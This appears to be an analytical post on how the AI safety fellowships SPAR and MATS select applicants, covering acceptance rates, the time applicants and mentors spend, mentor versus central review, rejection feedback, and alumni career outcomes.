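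SPAR's figures also don't show how much a given person would gain by applying to more projects. Each application is another chance, so it must help somewhat, but people who sent eight probably had more free time or a wider range of skills than people who sent one. In other settings the pattern can reverse. According to NRMP's *Unmatched U S Allopathic Seniors in the 2015 MRM* (2024), strong US medical students who failed to match to a hospital residency had sent significantly more applications than those who matched, and had attended about as many interviews.

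MATS has better data on this, because it scored applicants centrally before they chose streams. In MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* (2026), mentors ranked 5.5% of the people who applied to one or two streams and 29.5% of those who applied to 16 to 20. The people who applied widely also had much higher scores, and MATS concludes that the number of streams matters little once the score is taken into account, but its own results don't fit that conclusion. In the model with both factors, the number of streams has the larger coefficient, 0.28 against 0.19 for the score. People who applied to three to five streams had almost the same average score as people who applied to one or two (1.37 against 1.29), yet mentors ranked 18.7% of them, compared with 5.5% of the people who applied to one or two.

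Applying to about four streams instead of one or two therefore probably helped, although some of the difference may come from people whose skills suited more streams. The benefit of applying to more than that is less clear. Mentors ranked 17.5% of the people who applied to six to ten streams, slightly less than in the next group down, even though these applicants had much better scores.

### Acceptance rates at SPAR and MATS

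SPAR accepted around 18% of applicants in Fall 2025, according to yeedrag, who applied to five projects that round and got in. Kairos (2026) reported 2,400 and 6,000 applications for the next two rounds. These figures probably refer to people rather than applications to individual projects, because Kairos cited more than 2,000 applicants per round when it advertised for a head of SPAR.

| Round | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
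|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, Fall 2025 | – | 309 | about 18% |
| SPAR, Spring 2026 | 2,400 | more than 400 | about 17% |
| SPAR, Fall 2026 | 6,000 | well over 500 expected | at least 8% |
| MATS, Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

The Summer 2025 rate divides the 98 fellows in MATS's *Summer 2025* by the completed applications in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). Including applicants who entered the first stage but never finished lowers the rate to 4.3%. In Summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 12% of the 1,059 applicants whose applications reached the mentors, still below SPAR's overall rate a few months earlier.

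MATS has also become much more selective about mentors. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in Summer 2022, about half in Summer 2025 (57 of 115) and 27% for Winter 2026.

None of these acceptance rates measures how well a program chooses people. SPAR's rate fell by about half between Spring and Fall 2026, mainly because applications rose two and a half times. Mentors made the choices in both rounds. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, though the number of strong ones has also grown, and says many applicants cite recent events such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. A program can also change its rate by changing what it offers. If MATS stopped paying fellows, fewer people would apply and its rate would probably rise, even if staff and mentors judged applications the same way.

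Pay and hours affect who applies as well as how many. A student in Nairobi with ten free hours a week can do SPAR without a visa or a break from university, but someone who needs those hours for paid work can't. MATS covers living costs, which helps people without savings, but most fellows have to leave home for three months.

### Time spent by applicants and mentors

Yeedrag recorded how long each application took. SPAR took 9 hours, 8 on the forms and 1 in interviews. MATS took 22 hours, including 13 on questions for individual streams, and ended in a rejection. Astra took 17.5 hours and MARS took 4. ERA, where staff make the whole selection, took 3.5 hours and ended in an offer.

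These hours depend as much on the order of the work as on who chooses. ERA asked for a short form first and held its longest interview last, so most people it rejected had spent only a couple of hours. MATS asked for stream answers early in the round yeedrag applied to, but has since changed this for its Empirical track. The comparison is also a bit unfair to MATS, because yeedrag reused polished MATS answers in other applications and Astra accepted the same coding score and references.

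If SPAR's 6,000 applicants for Fall 2026 each spent half as long as yeedrag did, they spent 27,000 hours in total. That is 54 hours for each of the 500 places, while the research itself may take a mentee as little as 65 hours. Some of that time isn't wasted, because applicants learn from reading papers and designing experiments, but people who don't get a place still spend most of those hours.

The main burden on mentors is reading applications, which takes up to about 21 hours for the most popular SPAR project at five minutes an application. MATS screens applicants centrally before mentors read their applications. Its figures on how many streams people applied to in Summer 2026 imply about 8,900 stream applications from the 1,059 people whoumped this screening. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 100 mentors, so there were about 89 applications per mentor, or over seven hours of reading at the same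 speed, unless mentors in the same stream divided them up. If the 1,144 people already screened out had applied to as many streams each, the total would have roughly doubled. They would probably have applied to fewer, so central screening saved mentors at most about half the reading.

Limiting the number of applications per person would also reduce mentors' reading. A limit of ten streams would have removed about 2,300 of the 8,900 applications. SPAR's advice to apply widely helps each applicant but gives every mentor more to read.

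### Whether mentors choose better

A mentor knows what a project needs, and projects' needs differ too much for a single formula to suit them all. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* (2026) compares each stream's ranking of applicants with the central score. Across 25 streams, the correlation ran from −0.60, where mentors tended to prefer people with lower scores, to +0.88, where they nearly followed the score. Many streams ranked fewer than ten people, so the extremes are partly chance, but preferences also varied by field. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026), interpretability mentors put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while control mentors cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

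The same analysis gives some idea of how many good candidates a central score can miss. MATS sent mentors 118 extra applicants with low scores, and the mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 18% of all the applicants who reached them. Most of the 1,144 applicants MATS screened out were probably weaker than these 118. But if mentors would have ranked even 2% of the 1,144, that would add 23 people to the 189 they did rank.

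Mentors may want different people without being any better at predicting who will do good research. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) tests how well application data predict the ratings mentors later give their fellows. The data explained 8% of the variation in Winter 2024–25, 34% in Summer 2025 and 26% in Winter 2026. These figures are probably too high, since each model was fitted to fewer than 70 people. Coding test scores predicted admission in three rounds but had almost no correlation with later ratings. Admitted fellows mostly had good scores, which makes a correlation harder to find, but MATS should have expected more from a test that everyone had to take.

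The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two arrangements is MATS's change of system. Streams reviewed all their own applicants in Winter 2024–25 and Summer 2025, and staff took over part of the review for Winter 2026. Mentors' average rating of their fellows in the three rounds was 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten, and the share of fellows rated eight or higher was 33%, 25% and 40%. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) finds no clear improvement. The round with some central review had the highest ratings, but the difference is small, the mentors changed between rounds, and in every round they were rating people they had picked themselves. I take this as weak evidence that central review did no harm.

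Central review doesn't seem to have changed the balance between men and women much either. In MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026), women met the mentors' standard slightly more often than men in two of four rounds and slightly less often in the other two. In Summer 2026, the first fully central round, 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men met it, a gap small enough to be chance.

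Mentors' commitment is harder to measure. Mentors volunteer their time in both programs, and a researcher who can't choose who joins the project has less reason to offer it. A mentor who picked someone may also try harder when the work goes badly. Both effects seem likely to me, but I know of no data on either.

### Crowding and uneven standards

If SPAR accepted 309 people at a rate of 18%, it had about 1,700 applicants in Fall 2025, and roughly one in seven applied to the most popular project. SPAR says well-known mentors and organizations usually attract the most applicants. To counter this, it marks less competitive projects with a "Fewer applications" badge, which applicants can filter by. SPAR warns that the badge can quickly become inaccurate. If 35 more people see it and apply to a project with five applicants and four places, the acceptance rate falls from 80% to 10%.

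Crowding also means that standards differ between projects. The thirtieth-best applicant to the most popular project may be much stronger than someone who got into a project with five applicants. An applicant who wanted to be judged fairly on general ability would have good reason to complain. SPAR's answer is that mentors want particular skills and that any of its projects offers useful experience. This is a reasonable defense for a training program, especially as mentors with few applicants don't have to accept any of them. The defense is weaker for applicants with common skills, such as basic Python and a few machine learning courses, who are plausible candidates for many projects but don't stand out for any.

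A common first screen makes the early standard more consistent, but mentors' standards still vary afterwards. If the central formula undervalues an applicant, that person doesn't reach any mentor, whereas a SPAR applicant whom one mentor undervalues can still apply to another project.

### Feedback

SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and those accepted can be small, and that other mentors may judge them differently next time. That is probably true, but it doesn't tell applicants whether they narrowly missed a place or need another year of study. However, SPAR has a separate rejection letter for top applicants. MATS has different letters for different stages, and one person who reached the mentors received long comments on their work test, many written with a language model.

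People in the field have proposed sorting rejected applicants into four groups and giving each group different advice: near misses, people who need more training, people in the wrong field for that program, and people unlikely to succeed. ML4Good, which runs introductory AI safety courses, already has seven versions of its rejection letter. SPAR could do something similar if mentors marked each rejected application with one of the four groups. At five seconds each, the mentor with 249 applications would need about 20 more minutes. The last group would need a tactful letter, and some mentors would mark people carelessly, but even a rough label would be more useful to applicants than being told to apply again.

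Applying again can work. In Summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Among Empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. Some returning applicants had improved since their last attempt, but others were probably near misses from the start, and people with little chance are more likely to give up than reapply.

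Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a database where programs can share information about applicants who consent. A mentor with room for only one of two excellent candidates could then refer the other to a different program.

### Careers and publications

Kairos found that around 80 people who had gone through its programs now work full-time at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for what each past participant was doing, and staff checked the results by hand. The figure includes Kairos's workshops and support for university groups, and Kairos gives no separate number for SPAR. Since Kairos has trained more than 1,000 people, about 8% at most now have such a job, although many are still students or finished only recently.

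Kairos calls the count conservative and believes its programs caused a large fraction of these careers. It cites surveys from before and after the programs, and the fact that many of the 80 had taken part only in Kairos programs. It didn't compare the 80 with rejected applicants, some of whom must have found similar jobs. For SPAR itself, *SPAR Spring 2026* mentions jobs in AI safety and papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, but gives no totals.

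MATS reports much higher numbers. It says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that the program has produced more than 215 research publications in four years. The 75% isn't directly comparable to SPAR's share of the 80, because MATS counts work in a field and Kairos counts full-time jobs at particular organizations. MATS also selects people who are much closer to ready for such jobs, so more of them would have found one without the program.

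The more detailed MATS reports have the same problem. In a retrospective on 36 scholars who stayed for a four-month extension in 2024, MATS found that 75% had published their research in some form. It also found that about five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had no job, but the follow-up reached only 18 people, so these percentages represent 11 people and three people. The scholars in the extension had also passed a further round of selection, in which MATS accepted 72% of applicants.

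In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure may overstate the program's effect, since it includes people who answered only "possibly" and alumni may be generous to a program that paid them. When MATS asked the 63 scholars of its Winter 2023–24 round what they might otherwise have done, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. At least some of them would have stayed in the field without MATS.

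In a later survey, from 2025, alumni described how MATS had helped them. MATS (2026) reports that 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Only 123 alumni responded, and successful ones were probably more likely to. Still, the answers suggest that part of the benefit comes from having been selected. An employer who sees MATS on a resume knows that the person got through a difficult selection process, whatever they learned afterwards. An employer can infer less from SPAR on a resume because its mentors' standards vary so much, so a reference from the mentor may matter more.

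Some people use SPAR as a step toward MATS. Among 218 MATS alumni with public LinkedIn profiles, 13 had moved directly between the two programs, more than between MATS and any other fellowship. The true number is probably higher, since people often leave smaller programs off their profiles. But we don't know how many SPAR mentees applied to MATS, so we can't tell whether SPAR improved their chances of getting in.

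No AI safety fellowship appears to have published a comparison between the people it accepted and those it narrowly rejected. MATS could start with the 63 people whom mentors ranked in Summer 2026 but who didn't get an initial offer. SPAR has no common score for applicants, but it could ask each mentor to name the best applicant they turned down. With 130 mentors, that would give up to 130 close comparisons per round, each between applicants for the same project judged by the same mentor.
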